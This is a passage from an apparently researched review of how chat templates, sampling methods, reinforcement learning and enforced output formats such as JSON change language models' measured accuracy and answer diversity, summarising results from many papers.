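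Some of the MedCalc scores also look like copying errors. Without an example, the base versions of SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, which come from different developers, have identical scores in six of the seven categories. In all seven categories, the base version of Qwen3-8B has the same score without an example as the much smaller Qwen3-0.6B has with one. The largest gap reported on MedCalc without an example, 33 points for Llama3-3B when the models reason step by step, depends on one of these suspect rows.

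On Math-500, the gap between the chat and base versions depended heavily on which program graded the answers. With the standard grader, the chat version of Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% and the base version 88.8%, a gap of 10.8 points. With a second grader, Math-Verify, they scored 84.4% and 85.2%, a gap of 0.8 points. For Qwen3-8B, switching to Math-Verify eliminated a gap of 12.4 points. When the researchers checked answers by hand, they found that Math-Verify had rejected a correct answer of one quarter because the model used a different typesetting command for the fraction. Both graders had rejected the bare letter "C" where the answer key had the same letter in brackets.

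One large difference remained when the grader changed. The chat version of Llama3-3B beat its base version by 38 points with the standard grader and 31 with Math-Verify. The chat model's attempts were less varied, so the sampling method can't explain its lead. Chat training seems to have improved this small model's performance on difficult mathematics, but it is unclear from this comparison whether the training taught new skills or made existing ones easier to use.

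Munjal and colleagues also report that chat models do much worse on the altered mathematics problems than on the originals, and take this as a sign of weak generalisation. Kimi-K2's score, for example, fell from 94% to 76%. They give no matching scores for the base models, so the drop is not evidence that chat training caused the weakness. The size of the drop again depends on the grader. Qwen3-14B's score fell by 38 points with the standard grader and by 16 with Math-Verify.

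### Chat models level or ahead

The differences are much smaller when researchers read both models' answers in the same way. *Epidemiology of Large Language Models* (Plečko, Okanović and colleagues, 2025) tested knowledge of population statistics, such as how common diabetes is among people of a given age and income. Its appendix compares base and chat versions from five model families on 94 tasks. The chat version did at least as well as the base version in every family, although some chat models scored lower on individual tasks.

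Answers were taken directly from the probabilities that each model gave to the answer letters, which avoids having to extract an answer from free text. But answering with a letter is a skill that chat training may improve. The scoring also hides some differences, because any model that does no better than a simple baseline gets zero. Many of the chat models' gains were rises from zero to a positive score, and all the models did poorly overall. The result is stronger evidence that chat training did no general harm than that it added or uncovered much knowledge.

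Trott, Taylor and colleagues (2026), in *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, gave 41 open models stories like the one about Maxi's chocolate. In one, Marta moves David's wine from the garage to the fridge while he is out. The researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to "garage" and "fridge" after the words "David thinks the wine is in the". They used 192 passages, including versions in which the character sees the move. Larger models did better, but chat training did not significantly predict accuracy once the researchers accounted for model size and the amount of training text. The base and chat versions of the 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 both scored about 74.5%, the highest of any model tested.

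Unfinished sentences might put chat models at a disadvantage, so Trott and colleagues tested the 21 chat models again in an appendix. They put each story in the model's own chat template, asked where David thinks the wine is, and measured the model's probabilities for what came next in a partly written reply. Average accuracy rose from 59.4% to 62%, and the best models did not improve. The new prompt added both the template and a question, so the gain of about 3 points can't be attributed to either one alone. Still, the small gain shows that testing with plain text had not greatly understated these models' ability.

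Some evidence also suggests that chat training can improve answers without changing much inside the model. In *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, He, Nie and colleagues (2024) tested the base and chat versions of Llama2-7B, Llama3-8B and Qwen-7B on pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". Like Hu and Frank, they used direct questions and sentence probabilities, but they also trained probes to tell good sentences from bad ones. On syntax, the probes scored 97% and the direct questions 56%, where guessing would give about 50%.

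Chat training did not significantly change the probe scores, but it significantly improved answers to the direct questions about grammatical form. The simplest explanation is that the base models already encoded the grammar and chat training helped them answer questions about it. Answers to questions about word meaning, such as whether a helmet or a cap can absorb shocks, stayed about the same.

This result covers only three fairly small, old models. It also does not show that chat training leaves factual knowledge unchanged, because grammar appears in almost every sentence of the training data, while a rare fact may appear only a few times.

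### Removing the template when the model writes its answer

Testing the same chat model with and without its template gives a cleaner comparison. Several researchers have done this, mostly as a side check on another experiment. The template often lowered scores, but frequently because of the form of the answers.

*Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (Westerhoff, Olbrich and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest drop. In an appendix check, six models each answered 200 mathematics questions with and without the chat template, with the questions worded the same both times. All six were less accurate with the template. Qwen3-32B fell from 40% to 1%, and LLaMA-3.2-3B from 20.5% to 2.5%. Two of the other drops were too small to mean much with 200 questions. Qwen2.5-3B got four fewer questions right (2 points), and Qwen3-8B got one fewer (half a point).

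The models had only 50 tokens to answer, and an answer counted only if it appeared in a specified box format. A model that started to explain its working could run out of tokens before giving its answer. Even without the template, raising the limit to 1,024 tokens increased Qwen3-32B's accuracy on the hardest of five groups of questions from 5.6% to 37%. A test with a 50-token limit is therefore weak evidence of how the template affects what the model can work out.

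Westerhoff and colleagues' larger tests also show that the way a prompt uses the template affects accuracy. On 10,000 questions, Qwen3-32B scored 34.8% with their plain-text prompt and 51.4% with a prompt that used the template and presented the worked example as an earlier exchange between user and assistant. The wording and grading program also differed, so the gain can't be attributed to the template alone, but the result does show that the template doesn't always prevent this model from answering. On another set of 1,651 questions, the researchers tested two prompts on three models at five levels of difficulty. The template lowered accuracy in 23 of these 30 comparisons and raised it in seven.

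*A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) found a similar problem when older chat models answered questions using retrieved documents. With the template, the models gave long replies even when told to be brief, and their measured accuracy fell. Llama 2 barely reached 3% accuracy with one set of instructions. But leaving out the template could also cause failures. When given fewer than four documents and no template, Llama 3 failed to interpret the prompt and produced random text.

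A long reply can contain the right answer and still fail a strict test. Someone reading it in a chat window still gets the answer. The failure reflects a real loss if the model leaves the answer out, or if another program needs the reply in a particular form.

Switching from one template to another can also affect scores. An appendix check in *CaLLM* (2026) compared the native chat template of Google's Gemma 3 with Alpaca, an older plain-text layout for instructions. On a suite of eight tasks, Gemma 3 averaged 0.21 with its own template and 0.31 with Alpaca. The gap was largest on tasks that required structured output. On a second suite, of 19 tasks, the averages were almost equal, although each template did better on some kinds of task. Both layouts contain instructions, so this check does not measure the effect of removing the template.

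An appendix to *On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024) reports tests in which models had to find a fact planted in a long text. Even when the researchers supplied the opening words of the reply to control for its style, most chat models scored a few points lower with the chat template than without it. The drop was larger when the researchers didn't supply those words. Because the answer was in the prompt, the tests measured how well the models used the text they were given, not how well they recalled facts from training.

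### Removing the template on factual questions

Mosolova and Seddah (2026) ran the largest of these tests on stored facts in *When Trivia Is Not Trivial*. They built a four-option multiple-choice quiz and asked 3,300 of its questions in six languages. One question was what is on the pin that Katniss, the heroine of *The Hunger Games*, received from a merchant. They tested 30 open models without a chat template and, in an appendix, repeated the test with templates on the 27 models that had them.

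For each question, the testing program compared the probabilities the model gave to the four answers and chose the most probable one, so the model did not write a reply. Reply length, token limits and answer extraction therefore cannot explain the differences in accuracy here, although they can in the mathematics tests.

The published averages cover different sets of models, so only the 27 models tested both with and without the chat template allow a fair comparison. On the 3,300 questions in French, their average accuracy was 52% either way, but individual models' accuracy changed by about 6 points on average. Fifteen did better with the template, eleven did worse and one stayed the same. The table shows some of the larger changes and the one model that did not change.

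| Model | Without template (%) | With template (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 39 | 50 | +11 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 66 | 75 | +9 |
| ALIA-40B | 65 | 65 | 0 |
| Aya Expanse-32B | 69 | 63 | −6 |
| Apertus-70B | 67 | 57 | −10 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 50 | 35 | −15 |

With 3,300 questions, random error in each score is under 2 points, so the larger changes are not due to chance. They are big enough to change which model looks more knowledgeable. Aya Expanse-32B scored 3 points higher than Llama-3.1-70B without the chat template and 12 points lower with it.

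These results count against the idea that chat templates generally block access to facts. They also show that testing a model in only one format can seriously underestimate what it has learned. Qwen3.5-27B scores 35% with the template, only 10 points above guessing, but 50% on the same questions without it. OLMo-3.1-32B, by contrast, scores lower in plain text.

A low likelihood score in the template may still overstate the problem for users. The test measures how likely the answer is as the first words of the reply, but a chat model may tend to begin with some thinking or a full sentence. The model could then score badly on the test but give the right answer in a real chat. Researchers could measure how much of the 15-point loss a user would notice by letting each model reply freely, with and without its template, and accepting any clear statement of the right answer.

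As with the two phrasings in WikiProfile, a model with equal totals in both formats, such as ALIA-40B, may still answer different questions correctly in each. Comparing the answers question by question would show how many facts the model can recognise in at least one format.

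## What is lost when only one answer is sampled

A chat reply is one sample from the answers a model might give. The template can change which answers are likely, but a user who asks once still sees only one. If the right answer is possible but unlikely, most users will get a wrong one and won't be able to tell from the reply that a better one was available.

### How often an unlikely answer appears

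Pass@k measures what repeated draws would recover. If each of *k* draws is right with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance that at least one is right is

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When p = 0.01, someone who asks once has a 1% chance of seeing the right answer. The chance of seeing it at least once in 100 draws is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%, and reaching 95% takes about 300 draws.

A benchmark score averages this over many questions, so models with the same single-answer accuracy can have very different scores at larger *k*. Suppose one model always solves half the problems and never solves the others, while a second model has a 50% chance of solving each problem on any attempt. Both score 50% on single answers. With ten draws per problem, the first still scores 50% and the second scores 99.9%, so a chat user who sees only one reply per problem misses much more of what the second model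 can do.

Even when pass@k is high, a user can access the knowledge only if someone picks the right answer from the samples. Software tests can do this for code, but most chat questions have no such check. Taking the most common answer usually fails when the right one has a 1% chance of being sampled. Asking the model to judge its own answers works only if it rarely accepts wrong ones. If it judged them as accurately as GPT 5.4 judged basketball scores in Davidson and colleagues' test, then from 100 samples containing one correct answer it would accept, on average, 0.8 correct answers and about 12 wrong ones.

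Lucky guesses also inflate pass@k. A model that picks at random among four options is right 25% of the time, but in ten draws it picks the right option at least once 94% of the time. Pass@k is therefore most informative when there are many possible answers and the grader checks the working. A low score also doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, since Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues found cases where a model never produced the right answer in 1,000 samples although its internal states ranked it correctly.

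### How the chat template narrows the range

Repeated sampling recovers little if the samples are all alike, and chat templates tend to make them more alike. In *The Price of Format*, Yun, An and colleagues (2025) tested five small chat models, including Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, with each model's full chat template and with the instruction alone. For six tasks, such as explaining how muscles grow or finishing a story, the models wrote ten responses to each of 512 prompts. For three more, they produced 1,024 news items, travel recommendations or book recommendations.

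To score the first six tasks, the researchers converted each response into a vector **e** that represents its meaning. They averaged 1 − cos(**e**ᵢ, **e**ⱼ) over all pairs of responses to the same prompt, so higher scores mean more variety. For the other three tasks, they measured how evenly the responses spread over topics, places or titles. The bare instruction produced more variety than the template in 41 of the 45 combinations of model and task. On one story-completion task, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 0.20 with the template and 0.38 without it. In a news-headline example, the replies with the template were overwhelmingly about science, while those without it also covered sport, health and politics.

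The special tokens are only part of the cause. In a test on three models, Yun and colleagues first replaced the tokens with meaningless ones and then removed them, leaving just the words "user" and "assistant". The answers became somewhat more varied, but still much less varied than with the bare instruction, so even a faint resemblance to a conversation seems to narrow the answers. Raising the temperature added less variety with the template than without it. Asking the model to be creative usually closed only part of the gap.

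Extra variety is useful only if some of the extra answers are good. Yun and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B on templated conversations, drew 32 answers to each of 805 questions and used a separate scoring model to choose the best. Results were better with the template than without it, however many answers the scoring model could choose from. On this test, the wider range of answers produced without the template did not contain better ones. Results on benchmarks with fixed answers were mixed. Dropping the template cut the model's accuracy on school arithmetic from 39% to 24% but raised its score on a programming test from 16% to 30%.

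Some of the variety probably arises because bare instructions are unfamiliar to a model trained to answer inside a template. A version fine-tuned only on bare instructions lost most of the extra variety on two of the three story tasks, but kept it on several other tasks. This version gave better answers than the templated one when the scoring model chose the best of several, so good answers don't depend on role markers.

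*What LLMs Think When You Don't Tell Them What to Think About?* (Kwon and Zou, 2026) reports a similar effect in newer and larger models. Kwon and Zou asked 14 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, with and without the chat template. Most of the metaphors written with the template described time as a river or a weaver, while those written without it also described time as a mirror, an architect, a currency and a shadow. They support this with a plot and examples, but no score for variety. In their main experiment, they gave 16 models neutral openings such as "Actually," without a template, and 6.8% of the outputs broke down into a repeated phrase.

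These experiments mostly concern stories, recommendations and metaphors. They show that the template hides much of what a model could write, but showing that it also hides knowledge would require different evidence, such as a lower pass@k on factual questions when the template is used.

### Asking for several answers at once

Users of a commercial chat service usually can't remove the template, but they can ask for several answers in one reply. *Verbalized Sampling* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the loss of variety to the human judgements used in chat training, because people who compare replies systematically favour familiar text. A direct request then tends to produce the same typical reply each time. The paper proposes asking the model instead for a set of responses with the probability of each.

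The request for probabilities may be unnecessary. In an appendix to *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every possible answer. They used 23 questions with a fixed set of answers, such as naming a country in North America, and 92 open-ended ones, such as telling a joke. Their coverage score is the total quality of the distinct answers divided by the highest total possible for that number of answers. For the fixed sets, this is the share of valid answers the model found. The table gives coverage in percent after 50 answers.

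| Request | Llama 8B, fixed sets | GPT-4o, fixed sets | Llama 8B, open-ended | GPT-4o, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List all answers | 88.6 | 89.8 | 10.0 | 11.0 |
| List all answers with probabilities | 89.8 | 84.3 | 9.2 | 8.7 |
| Original verbalized sampling prompt | 79.2 | 68.6 | 9.1 | 7.3 |

Asking for probabilities in the plain request helped in one case, by about a point, and hurt in the other three. The original prompt did even worse, but it also puts its instructions in a system message and requires a tagged format. When Liu and colleagues used that layout without asking for probabilities, Llama's coverage of the fixed sets was only 72.0%, and asking for them raised it by 7 points. The layout therefore seems to do more harm than the request for probabilities.

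Asking for a list produced more distinct answers than repeating the same question. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per question from 18 open models, using real requests from chat users. When they picked a model at random for each question, repeated requests for a single answer gave 13.7 distinct answers on average, and requests for a full list gave 27.8. But average quality fell from 4.9 to 3.7 on a ten-point scale, and answers got worse further down the list. More recent commercial models still repeat themselves when asked for a list. Of 50 answers each, GPT-5.4 gave 27 distinct ones and Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave about 24.

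All these questions have many acceptable answers. When a question has only one right answer, a list may include it, but the user still has to recognise or check it.

### Describing a distribution and drawing from it

Probabilities are more useful when the user wants to know a distribution, such as how the public would answer a survey question. Some researchers estimate this by having a model play many respondents and counting the replies. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026) found in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* that the replies vary far too little for this to work well.

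GPT-4o was first given simple instructions, such as to answer A with probability 0.7 and B with probability 0.3, and each request was repeated 200 times at a temperature of 1. It answered A every time. Asked for a random whole number from 1 to 100, it chose 42 in 78% of calls, and when told not to pick 42, it chose 37 in 52%. Raising the temperature could not fix this, because on some tasks the model favoured its first choice over its second by 14 in log-odds, or more than a million to one. Restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the service allows at most 2.

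Jang and colleagues measured error by total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the probabilities that two distributions assign to each answer. A model that always answers A when it should do so 70% of the time has an error of 0.3. Across five tasks, the average error was 0.52 when the model had to draw one answer per call and 0.03 when it described the distribution. However, the prompts stated the target distribution, so describing it required little more than repeating the instructions.

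The survey test is better evidence that the model has knowledge its individual replies don't reveal. For 100 questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans, GPT-4o answered as 100 imaginary people with specified traits such as age, income and party. The combined answers had an average error of 0.46. When the researchers asked once for the distribution of public opinion, with no imaginary people, the error was 0.22. Matching the imaginary people to real respondents did not make the first method more accurate.

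Part of this advantage may come from spreading the answers out. If the true shares are 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, putting everything on the most popular answer gives an error of 0.6, while an even split, which requires no knowledge of public opinion, gives 0.3. Halving the error is therefore weaker evidence that a model knows public opinion than it looks.

Chat training makes the problem worse. On five tasks with stated distributions, the average error rose from 0.19 in the base version of Llama-3.1-8B to 0.34 in the chat version, and from 0.20 to 0.54 for Qwen2.5-7B. For OLMo 2, the error rose with each stage of training after the base model, from 0.24 to 0.44. Jang and colleagues also moved the weights gradually from base to chat while keeping the prompt fixed, and the error rose as they did. The narrowing is therefore partly in the weights, and removing the chat template can't fully undo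 it.

Users can recover some of the variety by changing the question. Jang and colleagues varied the order of the options, the phrasing and the position of the personal description between calls, which reduced the survey error from 0.46 to 0.36. Changing only spaces, punctuation and the opening words had almost no effect.

### Power sampling

A single draw can also go wrong even when the model favours the right answer overall. A mathematical solution may be 600 tokens long. If each token had a 0.1% chance of a fatal error, 45% of such solutions would contain at least one. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) try to avoid such errors with power sampling, which favours whole answers to which the model assigns high probability. It aims to draw an answer *x* with probability proportional to p(x)^α, where p(x) is the model's probability for the complete answer and α is greater than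 1.

Suppose a model gives two possible answers probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4. Power sampling with α = 4 turns these into weights of 0.6⁴ = 0.1296 and 0.4⁴ = 0.0256, which normalize to probabilities of 0.84 and 0.16. If the second answer is right, power sampling makes the model less likely to give it.

Lowering the temperature applies a similar rule to each token separately, which can give very different results. Suppose one possible first token leads to a single answer with probability 0.4, and another leads to three answers with probability 0.2 each. The token with three answers is more likely overall, at 0.6, so sampling at a temperature of 0.25 produces it 84% of the time. Power sampling with α = 4 weights the two tokens by 0.4⁴ and 3 × 0.2⁴, so it produces the other token 84% of the time, because that token leads to the most likely complete answer.

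Computing the exact probabilities would require a sum over every possible text, so Karan and Du approximate them. Their program writes a block of 192 tokens, picks a random point in the text so far and rewrites everything after it. It keeps or discards the new version according to a rule that favours text that is more likely under the model. After ten attempts it moves to the next block. On Math-500 this generates nearly nine times as many tokens as ordinary sampling.

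Karan and Du compared the method with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning in which a model attempts each problem several times and training reinforces the higher-scoring attempts. They trained the GRPO models on mathematics problems. They also tested on HumanEval, which has 164 programming tasks, and GPQA, which has 198 multiple-choice science questions. The table gives single-answer accuracy in percent for two of their three models.

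| Model and method | Math-500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, ordinary sampling | 49.6 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, low temperature | 69.0 | 51.2 | 35.3 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, power sampling | 74.8 | 57.3 | 38.9 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | 78.5 | 53.7 | 39.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, ordinary sampling | 40.0 | 21.3 | 27.3 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, low temperature | 47.8 | 58.5 | 29.3 |
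| Phi-3.5-mini, power sampling | 50.8 | 73.2 | 36.4 |
| Phi-3.5-mini, GRPO | 40.6 | 13.4 | 35.9 |

Power sampling came close to GRPO on mathematics without any training. But on Math-500, lowering the temperature alone accounts for 19 of the 25 points that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained, and it takes no extra computation. On HumanEval, power sampling beat GRPO by about six problems with the same model. Its lead was much larger with Phi-3.5-mini, partly because GRPO made that model worse at programming.

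Talwar, Nemeth and Moss (2026), in *A Critical Look at Power Sampling when Test-Time Sharpening LLMs*, argue that the theory behind power sampling does not explain its success. They found that practical power samplers don't reach their target distribution and mostly just keep the most likely text. They built a simpler program that writes 16 answers in parallel and, every 64 tokens, keeps copies of only the four most likely. On Math-500 with the base model Qwen2.5-7B, it scored 70.0%, compared with 70.6% for a faster version of power sampling and 63.1% for low-temperature sampling.

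Fine-tuning models to match the power distribution more closely made the base model collapse into very short answers, since every added token lowers the probability of the whole text. Existing samplers avoid this only because they match the distribution inaccurately.

For chat users, the comparison between versions of the same model matters more. With the faster power sampler, the base version of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 39.0% to 70.6% on Math-500, but the chat version rose only from 73.1% to 76.9%, because chat training had already made most of those good answers likely. Fine-tuning the chat version towards mild sharpening (α = 1.5) still improved its pass@k at large *k*, but pass@k fell as α increased further. Talwar and colleagues take the improvement as a sign of latent knowledge that ordinary sampling rarely reaches, but cutting out random slips would produce the same improvement.

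The computing power the method requires also limits its use in a chat service. Faster approximations still need far more than ordinary sampling, according to *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026).

### Whether reinforcement learning only sharpens a base model

If sampling alone can match reinforcement learning, the training may only raise the probability of answers the base model could already give. Karan and Du cite several groups that have found evidence for this. Models trained with reinforcement learning do better than their base models when each gets one attempt, but the base models do better when both get many. In Karan and Du's own test on Math-500, GRPO's pass@k levelled off as *k* grew, while power sampling scored higher and eventually matched the base model.

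In contrast, *Beyond Distribution Sharpening* (2026) reports an advantage for training. In its tests on models with 4 billion parameters, reinforcement learning that rewards success on the task gave consistently higher single-answer accuracy than sharpening methods. Methods that only changed the sampling, including power sampling, did worse than ordinary sampling, though power sampling was competitive in some of the paper's other comparisons. The starting models may explain part of the disagreement with Karan and Du, since Talwar and colleagues found much smaller gains in a model that had already been trained for chat.

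The mathematics of the two methods explains why task rewards can do more. A common form of reinforcement learning penalises a model for moving away from its base version. Talwar and colleagues give the ideal result of such training as

π*(x) ∝ π_base(x) × exp(r(x)/β)

where r(x) is the reward for answer *x* and a smaller β allows a larger move. Suppose the base model gives the right answer 1% of the time, right answers earn a reward of 1, wrong ones earn 0, and β is 0.1. The training multiplies the weight of the right answer by e¹⁰, or about 22,000, and its probability rises to 99.6%. Power sampling follows from the same formula if the reward is the base model's own log-probability for the answer. It has no outside information about which answers are right. If the model gives a single wrong answer the other 99% of the time, power sampling with α = 4 reduces the right one to about one in 100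 million.

According to this formula, reinforcement learning never produces an answer to which the base model gives zero probability. This is a weak limit, because a language model gives almost every text some tiny probability. In practice, training is limited because it can reward only the answers the model produces. If each attempt at a problem has a 1% chance of being right, eight attempts will include a right answer only about 8% of the time. Loss of variety makes right answers harder to find, and *PRISM* (2026) reports that models still return to the same solutions after their later training, which stalls further improvement.

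Higher accuracy on single answers can't settle the dispute, because training could raise it by making correct answers the base model already produces more likely. Stronger evidence would come from problems that the trained model solves reliably but the base model fails across a very large number of samples, with graders checking the working to rule out lucky guesses. Even then, the base model might produce the correct answer too rarely for it to appear in the samples.

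## How required output formats affect answers

Developers who need output that another program can read usually ask for JSON, a text format that puts labelled fields between curly brackets. They can request the format in the prompt, enforce it with constrained decoding, or do both. Either step can lower accuracy, but in most experiments the request has lowered it more than the constraint has. The largest losses have come from formats that let the model write little reasoning before its answer.

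### How a constraint changes the probabilities

An instruction to use a format is part of the prompt, so it affects everything the model writes afterwards. A model that would have written ten lines of working may write two because it is filling in a field. Constrained decoding leaves the prompt alone and changes only the probability of each next token:

p′(x) = p(x) / Z if the format allows token *x*, and 0 otherwise

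Here Z is the total probability that the model gave to the allowed tokens.

Suppose a model has to say which way a road turns, and the format allows only "Left." and "Right." as answers. Without the constraint, the model starts with "Right" 60% of the time, but mostly as the start of "Right, let's look at the map", so a full stop comes next in only 10% of those cases. It starts with "Left" 40% of the time, and a full stop comes next in 90% of those cases. It therefore writes exactly "Right." 6% of the time and exactly "Left." 36% of the time, so 86% of the answers that already fit the format are "Left." The constraint allows both opening words and then forces the full stop, which makes the answer "Right." 60% of the time.

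*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) describes such masking as myopic because it checks each token without accounting for what is likely to follow. Several research groups have developed sampling methods to correct the distortion.

*Constrained Decoding* (Nguyen, Silva and colleagues, 2026) proves that a format constraint can't lower the probability of the right answer if that answer fits the format. The constraint divides the answer's probability by the product of the Z values along the way, and no Z is greater than 1. In the road example, "Right." rises from 6% to 60% and "Left." from 36% to 40%. The proof assumes that the prompt and any reasoning before the answer stay the same, so a format can still do harm if it stops the model from writing out working that would have led it to the right answer.

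### The first reports of a loss

*Let Me Speak Freely?* (Tam, Wu and colleagues, 2024) started the debate. It tested five models on school arithmetic (GSM8K), tracking objects that people swap, and giving the last letters of four names. It compared free-form answers with three ways of getting structured output: telling the model to use a format, turning on the provider's "JSON mode", and a two-step method in which the model answered freely and then converted its answer. JSON mode usually did worst, while the two-step method came close to free-form answers.

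On GSM8K, asking for JSON with particular fields cut GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy from 76% to 49% and Claude 3 Haiku's from 87% to 23%. Asking for JSON without specifying the fields made almost no difference to either model. Parsing errors probably account for some of Claude's loss, since 60% of its JSON answers to these problems had them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers had almost none, so its drop needs another explanation. On the letter puzzle, its JSON-mode responses always put the answer before the reasoning, so it gave the answer without first working through the problem.

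Kurt published a detailed criticism, *Say What You Mean*, later that year. His employer, .txt, sells structured-generation software, but he used the researchers' own data and released his code. He found that one JSON-mode prompt included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list any fields, whereas the free-form prompt specified the layout of the answer. With better-matched prompts, Llama-3-8B scored slightly higher with constrained output on all three tasks: 78% against 77% on arithmetic, 77% against 73% on the letter puzzle and 44% against 41% on swapped objects.

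Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, repeated the tests and got similar results for Llama-3-8B. But GPT-4o-mini still did worse with constrained JSON on the swapped-objects task. When the prompt had no worked examples, it scored 95% with free-form answers and 90% with constrained JSON. With three examples, the scores were 93% and 66%. On the other two tasks, the formats differed by at most 1.4 points. Poor prompts had therefore exaggerated the loss, but they didn't account for all of it.

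### Separating the instruction from the constraint

Lee and colleagues separated the two possible causes in a larger experiment. They tested six open models and four commercial ones on competition mathematics (MATH-500), graduate science questions (GPQA), logic puzzles (ZebraLogic) and open-ended writing. They asked for answers in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. For the mathematics problems, each format had a place for reasoning followed by a place for the answer.

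Every prompt described the task. The researchers varied whether it also included a formal statement of the format's rules (a grammar) or worked examples, and whether they used constrained decoding. They did not test constrained decoding with neither a grammar nor examples, because the model then wrote incoherent text. This left prompts with a grammar, examples, or both, each tested with and without constrained decoding, to compare with a free-form answer.

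The table gives averages over the three reasoning tasks, with thinking off. The last two columns show the change, in points, from free-form accuracy. For Claude and Grok, the last column covers only JSON, because their providers offer no other constraint.

| Model | Free-form accuracy (%) | Instruction only | Instruction and constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1 | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 62.5 | −6.6 | −8.7 |
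| OLMo-3.1-32B | 72.7 | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 67.7 | −3.5 | −6.7 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 42.9 | −3.4 | −4.8 |
| Nemotron3-nano | 56.2 | −4.9 | −4.3 |
| GPT-5-nano | 61.9 | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 70.8 | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6 | +1.2 | +1.6 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9 | +2.5 | +4.3 |

To find the source of the loss in the open models, Lee and colleagues kept the fullest prompt and only turned the constraint on or off. They tested 72 combinations of six models, three tasks and four formats, and found a statistically significant effect in 39. In 36 of those, the effect appeared with the instruction alone, and in the other three it appeared only with the constraint. On average, the instruction lowered scores by 3.9 points and the constraint lowered them by another 1.6.

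Failure to follow the format doesn't explain the loss of accuracy. The constraint raised the share of valid outputs from 56% to 92%, but accuracy, which counted right answers even in invalid formats, fell from 57.3% to 55.7%. Free-form answers were 61.5% accurate. Adding examples or the grammar to the prompt didn't close the gap with free-form answers either.

Of about 110,000 formatted answers, 71% were shorter than the free-form answer to the same question. Right answers turned wrong most often when the format had changed their length the most, and at the extremes more than 40% did. This suggests that the format cuts short or redirects the model's working. However, the researchers sampled only one answer per question at a temperature of 1, so some right answers would also have turned wrong on a second free-form attempt.

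Asking for LaTeX also lowered the quality score GPT-5.2 gave Qwen3-32B's writing, from 56.7% to 49.9%. Removing the LaTeX commands before judging didn't restore the score, so the markup alone doesn't explain the drop.

Three of the four commercial models lost no accuracy on average from the format instruction, but the older GPT-5-nano did. GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast improved on the logic puzzles, where the required fields seemed to make them apply the clues more carefully. Lee and colleagues can't tell whether the newer models avoid the loss because they were specifically trained on structured output or because they are more capable in general.

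GPT-5.4-nano is also the main exception to the finding that constraints do little harm. Enforcing JSON didn't reduce its accuracy on mathematics, but enforcing XML reduced it by 59 points and enforcing LaTeX by 29. Its answers became much shorter, and some contained only a placeholder statement that it would solve the problem. On one XML prompt it scored 30%, while GPT-5-nano scored 87%. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the newer model on constrained JSON and that the skill didn't carry over to other formats.

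Enforcing an output format can also reduce accuracy in very small models. In *The Constraint Tax*, Ray (2026) had Qwen2.5-1.5B turn 200 meeting requests into calendar entries. With JSON requested only in the prompt, 91.5% of the entries were correct, compared with 48% when the decoder enforced the same fields. Nearly all the errors under enforcement were wrong durations, such as 180 minutes for a 30-minute meeting. The model had written valid entries every time without the constraint, so a constraint that allowed every valid entry would have blocked almost nothing. The enforced version must have differed in some other way, perhaps by imposing an order or spacing that the model would not otherwise have produced.

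### False losses from reading the answer

Required formats can seem to reduce accuracy more than they do, because graders sometimes fail to recognize correct answers in formatted replies. Lee and colleagues first graded the mathematics answers with a program, which rejected "10%" where the key had "10" and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" where it had "3,5,7". These errors were rare in free-form answers and more common in formatted ones. When the researchers used a language model as the grader instead, the average loss on MATH-500 fell from 10.1 points to 6.6, so about a third of the original loss came from grading errors.

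The choice of grader can also distort free-form scores. Tam and colleagues used Claude 3 Haiku to pick out final answers. Kurt compared three ways of grading one set of their stored free-form answers to the letter puzzle, all from Llama-3-8B. Measured accuracy was 35% with a strict search pattern, 57% with Claude and 61% with a more flexible pattern.

Strict grading can overstate how useful a format constraint is to a human reader. Nguyen and colleagues tested ten open models, including Qwen3.5-27B, with identical prompts, and constrained output scored at least as well as unconstrained output throughout. On school arithmetic, Gemma 2 9B's score rose from 0% to 87% when the researchers enforced JSON, but only 0.2% of its unconstrained replies had passed the strict parser. Replies often failed because models wrapped their JSON in the markers that set off code in a chat window. A person could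 still have read those answers, although a program expecting bare JSON would have failed.

Other gains came from giving the decoder extra information. After free reasoning, Llama-3-8B scored 54% on the letter puzzle whether or not the decoder enforced JSON. Its score rose to 71% when the decoder also required exactly four letters, which corrected answers with missing letters or stray spaces.

### Answering first and formatting second

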